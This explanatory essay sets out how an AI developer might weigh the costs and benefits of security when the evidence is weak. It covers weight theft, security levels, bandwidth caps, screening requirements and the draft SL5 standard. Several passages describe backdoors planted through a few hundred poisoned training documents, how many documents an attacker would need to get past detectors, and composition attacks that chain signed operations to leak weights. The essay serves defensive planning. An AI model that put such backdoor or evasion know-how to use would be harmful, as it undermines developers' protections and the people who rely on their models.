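# Comparing the costs and benefits of AI security when the evidence is weak

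## The decision, the assets and the basic terms

AI security is the protection of advanced AI systems, and of the knowledge and equipment used to produce them, against theft, tampering and disruption. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, already pay for a good deal of it, including guarded data centres and staff who monitor networks for intruders. The US research organisation RAND argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that if AI improves quickly over the next few years, adequate security will require far more investment than companies seem likely to make, and that this investment must start immediately. A developer that accepts this argument still has to decide how much to spend and on what. It can get a price for a shielded facility, but nobody can tell it how many thefts the facility would prevent.

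### What the money protects

Security engineers group their aims into confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (preventing tampering) and availability (keeping the system running when its owner needs it). For an AI developer, confidentiality covers two different assets, the model itself and the knowledge of how to build it.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND concentrated on them because they condense everything that went into training, including the computing power, data and research. Thieves who copy the weights skip all of that. To run the model, they need enough computing power and the model's architecture (the structure that the numbers fill), which they may be able to infer from the file. They can then use the model without safeguards or monitoring. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, however, so the developer has a fair chance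 of noticing or slowing an attempt to copy them.

Research insights don't have the bulk of model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance by making them cheaper to train. Some fit into a few sentences, and the experts whom the RAND team consulted thought that even a very important one could leak in a chat at a party. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs computing power, data and engineers to apply a stolen insight, which can then improve every model the thief builds. The team's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication would have gained a lasting advantage, even without getting a model. Securing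 the systems that store weights does little to protect insights that researchers carry in their heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably buy much stronger protection for its weights than for its insights.

An attack on the integrity of training alters the model instead of stealing it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) separate sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests catch sabotage fairly easily. Subversion can take the form of a backdoor, a malicious behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears, and tests that lack the trigger will miss it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Frontier models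 are much larger, so applying the number to them is an extrapolation. The finding still matters for spending, because such documents can arrive with ordinary public data, and defences against weight theft don't stop them. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest level of protection, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) concede that nobody can yet reliably detect such material when a sophisticated attacker has planted it.

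That leaves availability, which Banerjee and Aarne think the market protects well because every outage loses revenue. This is plausible for ordinary outages but less so for war. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data that customers had stored only there. Most customers recovered from copies elsewhere, as Connor Martin recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026). But RAND lists additional, less secure copies of model weights among the routes to stealing them. Spending to protect one asset can therefore raise the risk to another, which is a reason to name the asset before estimating any benefit.

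### Attackers and security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack that a system at each level should withstand. It sorts attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the people, time and money behind them.

| Level | Class of operation | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
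| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with few resources but real access | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, with state resources | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

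The budgets in the bottom two rows probably understate what those attackers can do. RAND points out that once a state has built its hacking tools and its access to communication networks, it pays only the marginal cost of one more target. The attackers in the top rows may also be getting more capable. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, expects AI models to empower attackers with few resources (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). If he is right, a lone professional may soon do what used to take a team of ten, and a system that was secure enough against OC2 will become less secure even if nothing in it changes.

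A level describes a whole system, so excellent encryption does not make up for a technician who can be bribed to give attackers another path to the weights. A level is also not a probability. RAND defines SL4 as a system that can "likely" thwart most OC4 operations, and defines SL5 more weakly, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The lists of measures for each level are based largely on interviews with 32 experts, so they reflect what informed people considered the minimum rather than measured rates of theft.

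### Four designs for an invented developer

The example is an invented developer with a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The developer's model weights occupy 2 terabytes, and its planning period is three years. It is comparing four designs, each a complete security option.

- Design A is current practice.
- Design B is hardened access: the same network, with stricter logins and closer monitoring.
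- Design C adds a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that is the only place where anyone can use the weights. Hardware caps the speed of its outbound link.
- Design D is a fully isolated facility, with no network connection to the outside.

The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts current practice at real companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. This is its author's judgement, not an audit result, but it places design A roughly on the scale. The physical cap on output in design C keeps working even when an intruder has taken over the software, so a large file leaves slowly or not at all. The cap does much less to protect an insight that fits into one message. RAND lists a hardware limit on output among its SL4 measures and a completely isolated network among its SL5 measures, but neither measure is enough on its own for a design to reach that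 level.

### Baseline, expected loss and risk reduction

The baseline is what the developer would spend, and what would happen, if it made no new security investment. For the invented developer, that means staying with design A. The incremental cost of a design is its cost beyond the baseline. If the developer would build the site anyway, the price of the site is not a security cost, and including it in the cost of design D would make isolation look far more expensive than it is.

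Expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the loss it would cause. Risk reduction is the share of the baseline probability that a design removes. Suppose, with round numbers that serve only to show the sum and do not belong to the invented developer, that theft has a 10 per cent chance over three years and would cost $1 billion, and that some design removes 40 per cent of that chance:

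0.10 × $1 billion × 0.40 = $40 million

The design reduces the baseline expected loss of $100 million by $40 million. It costs an additional $20 million, so its return on investment is 100 per cent.

The calculation treats the loss as fixed and assumes that the design changes only its probability. This suits theft better than availability, where a backup reduces the loss from an attack but doesn't make the attack less likely. The calculation also doesn't specify whose loss to count. A developer may count only its own lost revenue, but stolen weights could also harm customers or national security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to quantify the impact of stolen insights and leave that judgement to each organisation.

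### Why one return figure misleads

An insurer pricing car theft can look up how many cars of a given model were stolen last year. The insurer does not know whose car will be stolen next but knows the rate fairly accurately, and another insurer with the same records would set a similar premium. Deep uncertainty means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them.

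The experts RAND interviewed had fairly similar views of what attackers of classes OC1 to OC3 can do, but they disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Both views imply that spending beyond SL3 adds almost no protection against the strongest states, because the weights are either already safe or impossible to secure. Only someone whose view falls between these extremes has a reason to pay for more security, and that person could estimate a very large benefit.

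A return-on-investment figure hides all this. In the sum above, if the chance of theft is 1 per cent instead of 10, the return on the same design at the same price falls from 100 per cent to minus 80. If the chance is 30 per cent, the return is 500 per cent. An executive can pick the high or low number depending on whether they want the project approved, and little in the public record would refute either choice. A developer can calculate the return from its own best guess, but a government that would bear part of the loss may have a different guess, and the calculation gives neither side a reason to accept the other's.

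Waiting for results does not help much, because the benefit is a theft that does not happen. The University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), a summary of a study by Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, uses the same formula for expected loss. It lists "invisible cost savings from prevented attacks" and extreme uncertainty about the probability of a breach among the difficulties of budgeting. Suppose the developer in the sum buys the design and three years pass without a theft. That outcome had a 94 per cent chance with the design and a 90 per cent chance without it, so it is almost no evidence that the design helped. There may also have been a theft that the developer did not notice, since a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state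 attacks they knew of had never become public.

Costs are easier to observe than benefits. Guards, hardware and construction all produce invoices, although slower research under the new controls does not. A single return figure combines these fairly firm numbers with a very uncertain estimate of the benefits, and readers cannot tell the two apart in the result.

### The order of work

If the estimate of benefit is the weakest part of the comparison, it makes sense to rely on it as little as possible. The developer therefore starts with hard requirements, which are pass-or-fail conditions a design must meet before anyone compares its cost. A condition such as "no single employee can copy the weights" may rule out a design without an estimate of how often employees try. The developer then works out the incremental cost of each design that passes.

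The developer estimates benefits only at that point. It gives each quantity as a range, with a lower value, an upper value and a statement of what the two ends mean. Without that statement, one reader might take the ends of a range from 1 to 30 per cent as absolute limits and another might take them as the views of two particular experts. The developer next chooses among the remaining designs by a rule that can handle such ranges. Before committing to its choice, it asks whether better information would be worth getting. It asks this last because it can tell which unknowns matter only once it knows what it would otherwise choose. A test that could not change that choice has no value for this decision, even if the security team would learn a lot from it.

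## Why hard requirements come before the cost comparison

Choosing a design by its total score can leave a developer without the security it is paying for. A developer that has four designs and little evidence about any of them may still prefer this method because it is quick and looks impartial. The developer scores each design on cost and security, weights the scores by importance and buys the design with the highest total. A design with inadequate security can then win because its low cost raises its total.

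### How a weighted score hides a flaw

Suppose the invented developer scores its designs out of ten for cost and security, with cheaper designs scoring higher for cost. Design B, hardened access, gets 9 for cost and 3 for security. Design C, the weight enclave, gets 6 for cost and 7 for security. The developer gives cost a weight of 0.6 and security 0.4, and these weights and scores are also invented.

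B: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6

C: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4

B wins because the scoring weights make one point on cost worth one and a half points on security. B's three-point lead on cost is therefore worth four and a half points on security, which is more than C's four-point lead there. If B scored 3 on security because an intruder could copy the model weights in under half an hour, its low price offsets that low score, and the total doesn't show the flaw.

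A small change in the weight on cost also reverses the ranking. B and C tie when that weight is 4/7, or about 0.571, so lowering it from 0.60 to 0.57 puts C first. Nobody has evidence that favours one of these weights over the other, so the choice of design depends on who sets the weight.

Decision researchers call such methods compensatory, because a strength in one attribute can make up for a weakness in another. This is reasonable when every option is acceptable and the options differ only in degree, but not when a weakness defeats the purpose of the purchase.

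### Screening in decision theory and safety regulation

The alternative is screening, in which the chooser applies pass-or-fail conditions first and compares only the options that pass. The economist Herbert Simon gave an early formal account of it in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), which asked how someone with limited knowledge and limited capacity for calculation could still choose sensibly. Such a person can sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead of putting an exact value on each. When a choice involves several values with no common measure, such as a job's salary and climate, Simon proposed that an option is satisfactory only if it meets a separate minimum for each value. A high salary therefore cannot make up for an unbearable climate.

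Simon's example of a minimum is a house seller who will accept any offer of at least $15,000. He anticipated the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 both pass, although any sensible seller prefers $25,000. One of his answers was that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. That answer doesn't apply to a developer who can compare all four designs at once. The developer should use the minimum to discard designs, then compare the ones that pass.

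People often do roughly this in daily life. Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, based a theory of choice on the habit of discarding options one attribute at a time. Thaler and Sunstein, in *Nudge*, give the example of someone looking for a flat who rules out every flat more than thirty minutes from work, then every flat above $1,500 a month, and so on. The search ends when only one flat remains, or few enough to compare with each other. If the person stops as soon as one flat is left, the order of the criteria can determine which flat it is. Hard requirements avoid this problem because a design must pass all of them, so the same designs remain whatever order they are checked in.

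Screening also saves work, because the chooser needs to know only whether an option meets a requirement, not by how much. Simon tried a similar shortcut on two chess positions by looking only for clearly won outcomes. He estimated that sixteen moves allowed about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. A developer with four designs has a much smaller search but saves effort in the same way, because nobody has to estimate how many thefts a failed design would prevent.

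Engineers who buy military equipment often write two values for a performance attribute, a threshold below which they will reject the system and an objective that they would like it to reach. British safety regulation goes further and states when cost may enter the argument. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defined three regions of risk in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces its present approach back to that document. Risktec, a risk consultancy, describes the regions as follows:

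- In the unacceptable region, risks are intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances, and the operator must reduce them.
- In the middle region, the operator should reduce the risk unless the cost would be disproportionate to the benefit.
- In the broadly acceptable region, the operator need do nothing more.

The weighing in the middle region comes from a Court of Appeal case about whether a mine owner had to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. HSE summarises the ruling as a duty to weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. An operator whose risk is above the limit cannot normally justify it by this weighing. HSE therefore applies the limit first and compares costs second, which is the order proposed here for AI security.

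HSE's limit differs in an important way because it applies to the risk itself. A regulator can enforce such a limit most easily where it can count accidents or model them with some confidence. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* holds that the three classes apply whether or not anyone can quantify the risk. The principle is sensible, but an inspector can't tell from it what to look at when the numbers are missing.

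### Requirements that an inspector can check

"The probability of theft over three years must be below 1 per cent" looks like a strict requirement. To check it from experience, the developer would need a large number of similar sites. Suppose the true probability were exactly 1 per cent at each site. A group of 299 sites would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through the three years without a single theft:

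0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

It would take about 300 similar sites with no recorded thefts to show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of theft is below 1 per cent, and this assumes that every theft is discovered. No developer has 300 such sites. An expert could supply an estimate instead, but whether a design met the requirement would then depend on the expert's opinion, and a manager who wants the design to pass can look for a more optimistic expert.

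By contrast, an engineer can check the requirement "A full copy of the weights needs at least 180 days to cross the boundary" using the file size and the top speed of the outbound link. The invented developer's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link of 10 gigabits a second carries that in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, while a link capped at 1 megabit a second needs 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

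| Design | Outbound link | Time for 2 terabytes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: current practice | 10 Gbit/s | about 27 minutes | fails |
| B: hardened access | 10 Gbit/s | about 27 minutes | fails |
| C: weight enclave | 1 Mbit/s, capped by hardware | about 185 days | passes |
| D: isolated facility | none | no transfer by network | passes |

B fails although it has stricter logins and closer monitoring than A. Those measures may well keep intruders out, but they don't slow anyone who gets in.

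Hard requirements should come first mainly because people can usually inspect a property of the design even when evidence about outcomes is weak. Nobody knows how often attackers would steal weights from a site like C, but an inspector can read the link's specification and then try to force more data through the link than the specification allows. Two inspectors should get the same answer even if they disagree completely about the abilities of foreign intelligence services.

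AI developers have started to use the same property. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights, and the draft SL5 standard of Thiergart and colleagues includes a hardware cap. Anthropic expects that its limits will eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights before its staff notice. A slow link gives defenders time to detect a theft, so even 180 days would help little if nobody were monitoring the systems.

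The requirement also has gaps, and the developer should write them down. Design C passes with only five days to spare, and it would fail if the file shrank below about 1.94 terabytes. A thief might be content with a compressed copy a quarter of the size, which would cross in 46 days. A developer who worries about this has to extend the requirement to compressed copies and lower the cap. The calculation also doesn't cover a technician who leaves with the weights on a drive, so the developer needs a separate rule about drives. No cap will stop leaks of research insights, which can get out through what RAND calls "low-bandwidth channels". A pass shows that one route is slow, but the developer still has to judge how far that lowers the probability of theft.

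### The price in service

The cap also slows legitimate output. A link of 1 megabit a second carries 125,000 bytes a second, or about 31,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at 4 bytes each. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small and now old model, generated about 220 tokens a second, according to a comment under the online essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). At that speed, the link could carry about 140 answers at once, which may be enough for a research group but is far too little for a mass public service.

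Better engineering can relax this limit only so far. In 185 days the link carries 2 terabytes, enough for 500 billion tokens of text or one copy of the weights, and the hardware cannot distinguish the two. A cap therefore suits a model whose useful output is small compared with its weights. The essay's author expected the two to be similar in size for a developer's best model, because if customers wanted vastly more text than the model had seen in training, the developer would probably do better to spend more on training a better one. The author gave the idea about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing attackers to get past the site's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. These are guesses by someone who disclaimed security expertise and later found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to release smaller models.

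The developer can get more out of the link by withholding the model's intermediate reasoning and sending only the finished answer. It can also compress the text. Halving the bytes per token would let the link carry twice as many tokens. The essay proposes compressing the text with the help of a second, weaker model. The receiving end needs that model to unpack the text, so the developer has to keep a copy of it outside the protected boundary, where it is easier to steal. The developer could also reserve its best model for its own researchers and serve the public a weaker one, but the lost sales would then belong in the cost of design C.

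### Deriving requirements from losses

A developer may require only what is easy to measure, such as the speed of a link. Deriving each requirement from a loss the developer will not accept helps prevent this. Safety engineers do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst lists the unacceptable losses, then the hazards (system conditions that can lead to those losses), and then the actions by people or machines that cause the hazards. Each of these actions gives the designer a constraint to enforce.

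For the invented developer, one loss is that an outsider gets a working copy of the weights. A hazard is that the weights can leave the boundary faster than the staff can react. An unsafe action would be that the gateway keeps sending at full speed while the security team investigates an alarm. The constraint is that the gateway must be physically unable to send a full copy in less than 180 days.

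A different loss leads to a different requirement. Suppose the developer will not accept a model that secretly serves someone else. One hazard is that unreviewed code can run on the training machines, so the developer could require that those machines run only code that two named reviewers have signed. An inspector can check this by trying to run an unsigned program. The 180-day test would not have revealed this hazard.

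SEI (2026), the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the security version of STPA as thinking like the defender, in contrast to red teaming, where testers take the attacker's side. It says that testers who red team generative AI concentrate on the model instead of the whole system and don't connect their findings to real-world harm. A developer still needs people to attack the system, since they may find a route that the analysis missed. But the developer can't work out from a list of successful attacks which losses it must rule out.

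Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, applied STPA to an AI data centre under threat from a state. They began with goals and losses, mapped the steps of the process onto a generic architecture, and cut every step and feature the facility didn't need. They then defined what each controlling part of the system had to do, and repeated the exercise. The resulting facility has fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. It accepts only restricted physical inputs, and its users have to tolerate delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

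That conclusion would count against B and perhaps against C, but the evidence for it is thin. Comer and Young presented it in a short set of slides, with praise from executives and no test against attackers. They also report that the work needs subject experts, and a facilitator when the team departs from the standard method. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is a stronger source on a similar facility. This peer-reviewed report covers sites that only run trained models and use links that physically carry data in one direction. RAND thinks developers could build such a site to SL5 today with proven technologies, though it still wants detailed design and prototypes first. In 2024 it thought no one could reach SL5. It recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity and fixed software make them unsuitable for most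 other work.

STPA has some practical support. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight and concerns accidents, not adversaries who adapt. Still, the pilot suggests that the method takes a manageable amount of work, particularly since a team can start with its worst losses and leave the rest for later.

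### What a requirement costs

Economists have an obvious objection, which is that a hard requirement treats meeting it as worth any amount of money. If a new design needed 179 days instead of 180 and saved $1 billion, the developer would have to reject it, though no real organisation values one day that highly. The objection also applies to public rules. In a report on whether the US government should promote stronger security among AI developers, RAND warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers.

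The reply is to calculate what the requirement costs and to report it. In mathematical optimisation, a shadow price is the amount by which the best attainable result would improve if someone relaxed a constraint slightly. For a choice among a few complete designs, the useful version is the extra cost that the whole requirement imposes by excluding cheaper designs:

shadow price = cost of the cheapest design that passes − cost of the cheapest design without the requirement

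Suppose the cheapest design of all costs $30 million and the cheapest one that meets the requirement costs $50 million (round numbers, not the invented developer's). The requirement's shadow price is the difference, $20 million. The developer can calculate it from these two costs without guessing how many thefts the requirement would prevent. The board can then decide whether it would pay $20 million for this property, and it should drop or relax the requirement if it would not. The requirement therefore doesn't have an infinite price, because someone with authority can always look at the figure and change the rule.

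A requirement's shadow price can mislead when there are several requirements. Suppose the same cheap designs fail both the 180-day test and a rule that no single employee can copy the weights. If the developer drops only one requirement, the other still excludes those designs, so each appears to cost nothing. Dropping both would save the whole $20 million. The developer should report the shadow price of the full set as well as that of each requirement.

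### Arbitrary numbers and tailored wording

Any threshold attracts the complaint that it is arbitrary (why 180 days and not 170?), and safety engineers hear it too. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, the consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues object to how industry uses limits of the kind HSE proposed. AI security has no settled number to copy, and Thiergart and colleagues list the right bandwidth threshold among their open questions.

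For the invented developer, the exact number matters less than it seems. Any threshold above 27 minutes and up to 185 days excludes A and B and admits C and D. What the number does affect is how tight the cap in design C has to be, and so how much service the developer gives up:

| Minimum time for a full copy | Fastest permitted link | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6.2 Mbit/s | about 193,000 |
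| 90 days | 2.1 Mbit/s | about 64,000 |
| 180 days | 1.03 Mbit/s | about 32,000 |
| 365 days | 0.51 Mbit/s | about 16,000 |

Halving the time doubles the service, so the developer can discuss the threshold in terms that its engineers and sales staff both understand. It should also give a reason for the number it picks, such as the longest time its security team has needed to find an intruder in an exercise. The threshold is still a choice, but other people can question the reason and repeat the calculation.

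A more serious worry is that someone will write the requirement to suit a design they already favour. Only D meets the requirement "The facility must have no network connection", which an advocate of isolation could present as neutral. C and D both meet "A full copy must need at least 180 days", as would any other design that achieved the same delay. The developer can make manipulation harder by writing requirements as properties instead of products, and by fixing them before it sees the suppliers' offers. It should also be able to trace each requirement to a loss. If the only justification for "no network connection" is that it prevents a fast copy, then the delay is the real requirement, and banning network connections excludes C unnecessarily. If there is another reason for isolation, such as keeping attack code out, the developer should state that as a separate requirement.

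### When no design passes

Simon accepted that his procedure does not guarantee a satisfactory option. He wrote that when people find none, they look for more options or lower their standards.

This could easily happen in AI security. A developer might require chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer and can physically handle the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues report that current commercial AI chips do not meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host's processor for isolation, and the protection that chip makers sell does not cover physical attacks. Developers can press suppliers for better chips, but new security features take years to develop, so more searching will not produce a design that passes this year.

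Lowering the standard is sometimes right, but it can also happen without anyone deciding to do it. A team under time pressure can start to treat "180 days" as a target, then as something merely desirable. To guard against this, one named senior person should sign a waiver that states which requirement the design fails, why the developer will go ahead anyway, and when the permission ends. HSE's scheme allows a similar exception in "extraordinary circumstances". The waiver does not make the design any safer, but it prevents a failed test from being treated as a pass, and it gives a regulator or a board someone to question.

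The developer should also include not building among its options from the start. It could postpone the model, train a less capable one, or decide not to hold weights that it cannot protect. Each of these would mean losing revenue and research, and the developer can estimate those losses as it would any other cost. Without such an option, the developer would end up choosing the least bad design, however bad it is. Continuing with the current setup, Design A, is not a substitute. The invented developer still uses Design A as the baseline for measuring costs, but the design fails the 180-day test, so the developer would need a signed waiver to keep it.

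## Security requirements that AI developers and standards bodies have set

The hypothetical developer wrote its own 180-day rule, but it can also borrow security requirements published by engineers, government agencies and other AI companies. A borrowed requirement helps with screening only if an inspector can test it and at least one design can meet it today. There must also be a penalty for failing the test, because without one a company will probably treat the requirement as advice.

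### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed set of requirements is the draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force released as version 0.1 in March 2026. The task force is a non-profit that works with security engineers from frontier developers and government. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay lists only what an organisation must add to the catalogue or change in it, so a company that already follows SP 800-53 can see what else SL5 requires.

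Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chips. It omits many ordinary controls, so a facility could meet every control in the draft and still fall short of SL5.

The draft calls for a network with no outside connection. The network may span several of the developer's sites if encrypted links join them. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The enclaves that hold the model weights sit within this network and accept only code that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively in the enclaves, and when AI models devise experiments, the code runs on confined machines outside them. Hardware caps the flow of data out of each enclave.

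Design C has the capped enclave and Design D has the isolated network, but the standard requires both, so neither design as described would meet it.

No developer can serve the public from such a network. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because their main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, which would earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access. A developer that depends on subscriptions would have to serve its customers with models kept outside SL5 protection.

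| Requirement | What an inspector can test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Whether any cable or radio link leads outside | Whether anyone can secure long links between sites |
| Weight enclave | Whether unsigned code runs | Whether signed programs can leak weights in combination |
| Hardware cap | The top speed of the link | How low the cap should be |
| Dual authorisation | Whether one person alone can complete a protected operation | Whether two people will collude |
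| Shielded facility | Signal strength outside the walls, alarm response times | How much shielding is enough |
| Vetted staff | Whether the checks took place | Whether the checks would expose a foreign agent |
| Screened data | Whether outside data can bypass the screening | Whether the screening catches a skilled attacker |

The developer can turn the inspector's tests into hard requirements. The uncertainties affect how much protection a design gives, so they belong in the later estimate of benefits.

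### Shielded rooms and vetted staff

The requirements for buildings are the easiest to inspect. The draft requires protected equipment to be kept in "Red Zones", which follow the relevant parts of ICD 705, a US intelligence directive on rooms for secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a shell without gaps. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and wireless devices are banned. People must enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following an authorised person in.

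Computers also give off faint electromagnetic signals that a state's spies can extract information from. The draft therefore requires shielding around the room and around each rack of enclave machines that process protected models. The rack shielding must cut signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. An engineer can check this with a transmitter inside the rack and a receiver outside. An inspector can also time the response to an alarm, which must come within 5 minutes where protected material lies in the open and within 15 minutes where staff have locked it in approved containers.

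Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. They also base the choice of ICD 705 rules on the losses the developer wants to prevent, which may be limited to theft of weights and keys or may include sabotage and theft of research insights. Soundproof walls, for example, do little to protect a 2-terabyte file but could stop someone from overhearing a research discussion.

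The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian from the top level. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that both people are needed to use it. An inspector can test this by asking one custodian to try using the key alone.

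### Aims that current techniques cannot meet

Thiergart and colleagues want two-person approval partly because they do not fully trust staff vetting. Staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances, but a private company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how it monitors staff. The draft leaves open whether a company can vet people well enough for SL5 without government help, such as shared information or new legal powers. A company can therefore meet a requirement today to interview the referees of everyone at the top two levels, but if it aims to employ nobody who works for a foreign intelligence service, it may never learn that it has failed.

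The gap is wider for data. Everything from outside, including training data and prompts, has to wait in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening. People then review the items that the screening flags, or a sample of them. An inspector can test whether a marked file gets past the staging area, but that test cannot confirm that the screening would catch malicious documents from a capable state, because nobody can yet catch those reliably.

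A simple calculation shows how demanding this aim is. In the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of such documents. An attacker who needs 250 to get through would have to plant 2,500:

250 ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 2,500

At a catch rate of 99 per cent, the attacker would need 25,000 documents, which may still be feasible when training data comes from the public internet. This calculation treats the documents as independent and assumes that nobody reacts to the ones the detector catches. Staff who found 2,250 similar malicious files would probably investigate, so detection could help more than calculated. However, a skilled attacker would first test the documents against known detectors, and the catch rate could then be far below 90 per cent.

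Signed code has a similar limit. Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", in which an intruder who controls the host computer runs permitted operations in an order that leaks data. Each operation has a valid signature and looks harmless on its own, so the invented developer's rule that two named reviewers sign all code would not stop the attack. The chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another remedy is to merge operations into larger blocks and verify that no block, or combination of blocks, can leak data. It is still unclear whether either remedy would work for all training and research tasks.

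The developer should not drop these aims just because it cannot test them. It can require all data to pass through staging, and record separately that the screening may miss a skilled attack. Otherwise, people could mistake following the procedure for being protected against the attack.

### Training across several sites

The cap on outgoing data makes it harder for companies to train one model in several places. During training, machines repeatedly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's weights. Under the draft, each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Companies must use encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the cap.

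With the invented developer's cap of 1 megabit a second, an enclave can send out 10.8 gigabytes a day. If a full set of gradients is as large as the weights, sending it once would take the same 185 days. A courier could deliver it the same day, but ordinary training needs far more frequent exchanges. If the machines exchange gradients every ten seconds, they make 8,640 exchanges a day, while a daily courier would allow only one.

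Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning might work with a daily exchange by courier, but they call this speculative. They also ask whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in series. If nobody can, they expect the rule about drives to severely limit or prevent this kind of training.

Companies are already moving away from training each model in a single facility. In the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated optical fibre so that they can train a model together in near real time. They warn that attackers could intercept traffic on such links, but offer no remedy specific to them. The invented developer has only one site, so for now it can adopt the single-facility rule without losing training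 capacity. Before it builds an enclave, it should consider whether it will need a second site within its three-year horizon.

### Blank numbers and self-certification

Many controls in the NIST catalogue contain a blank for each organisation to fill in. One requires regular tests of whether anyone can smuggle data out, with the interval left blank. The SL5 draft specifies neither that interval nor a speed for the hardware cap. It requires a limit that makes theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales". Even with a hardware cap of 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy out the invented developer's weights in less than two days. A developer therefore has to choose a number before it can use this requirement to exclude a design.

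The company also decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5 protection, and its own security chief or site security manager certifies the facility. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question. The concern is reasonable because the certifier works for the company that wants to use the building. The draft also sets no penalty for failure, and a company could avoid failing by not designating a model. The invented developer could partly address these problems by hiring an outside inspector and letting its board, rather than the project team, grant waivers.

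Opinions differ on whether anyone could meet the SL5 requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the taskforce, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls below SL5. It expects that, on the present path, AI research will probably reach the threshold of automation before any company reaches SL5, which would leave the draft's main use case unprotected.

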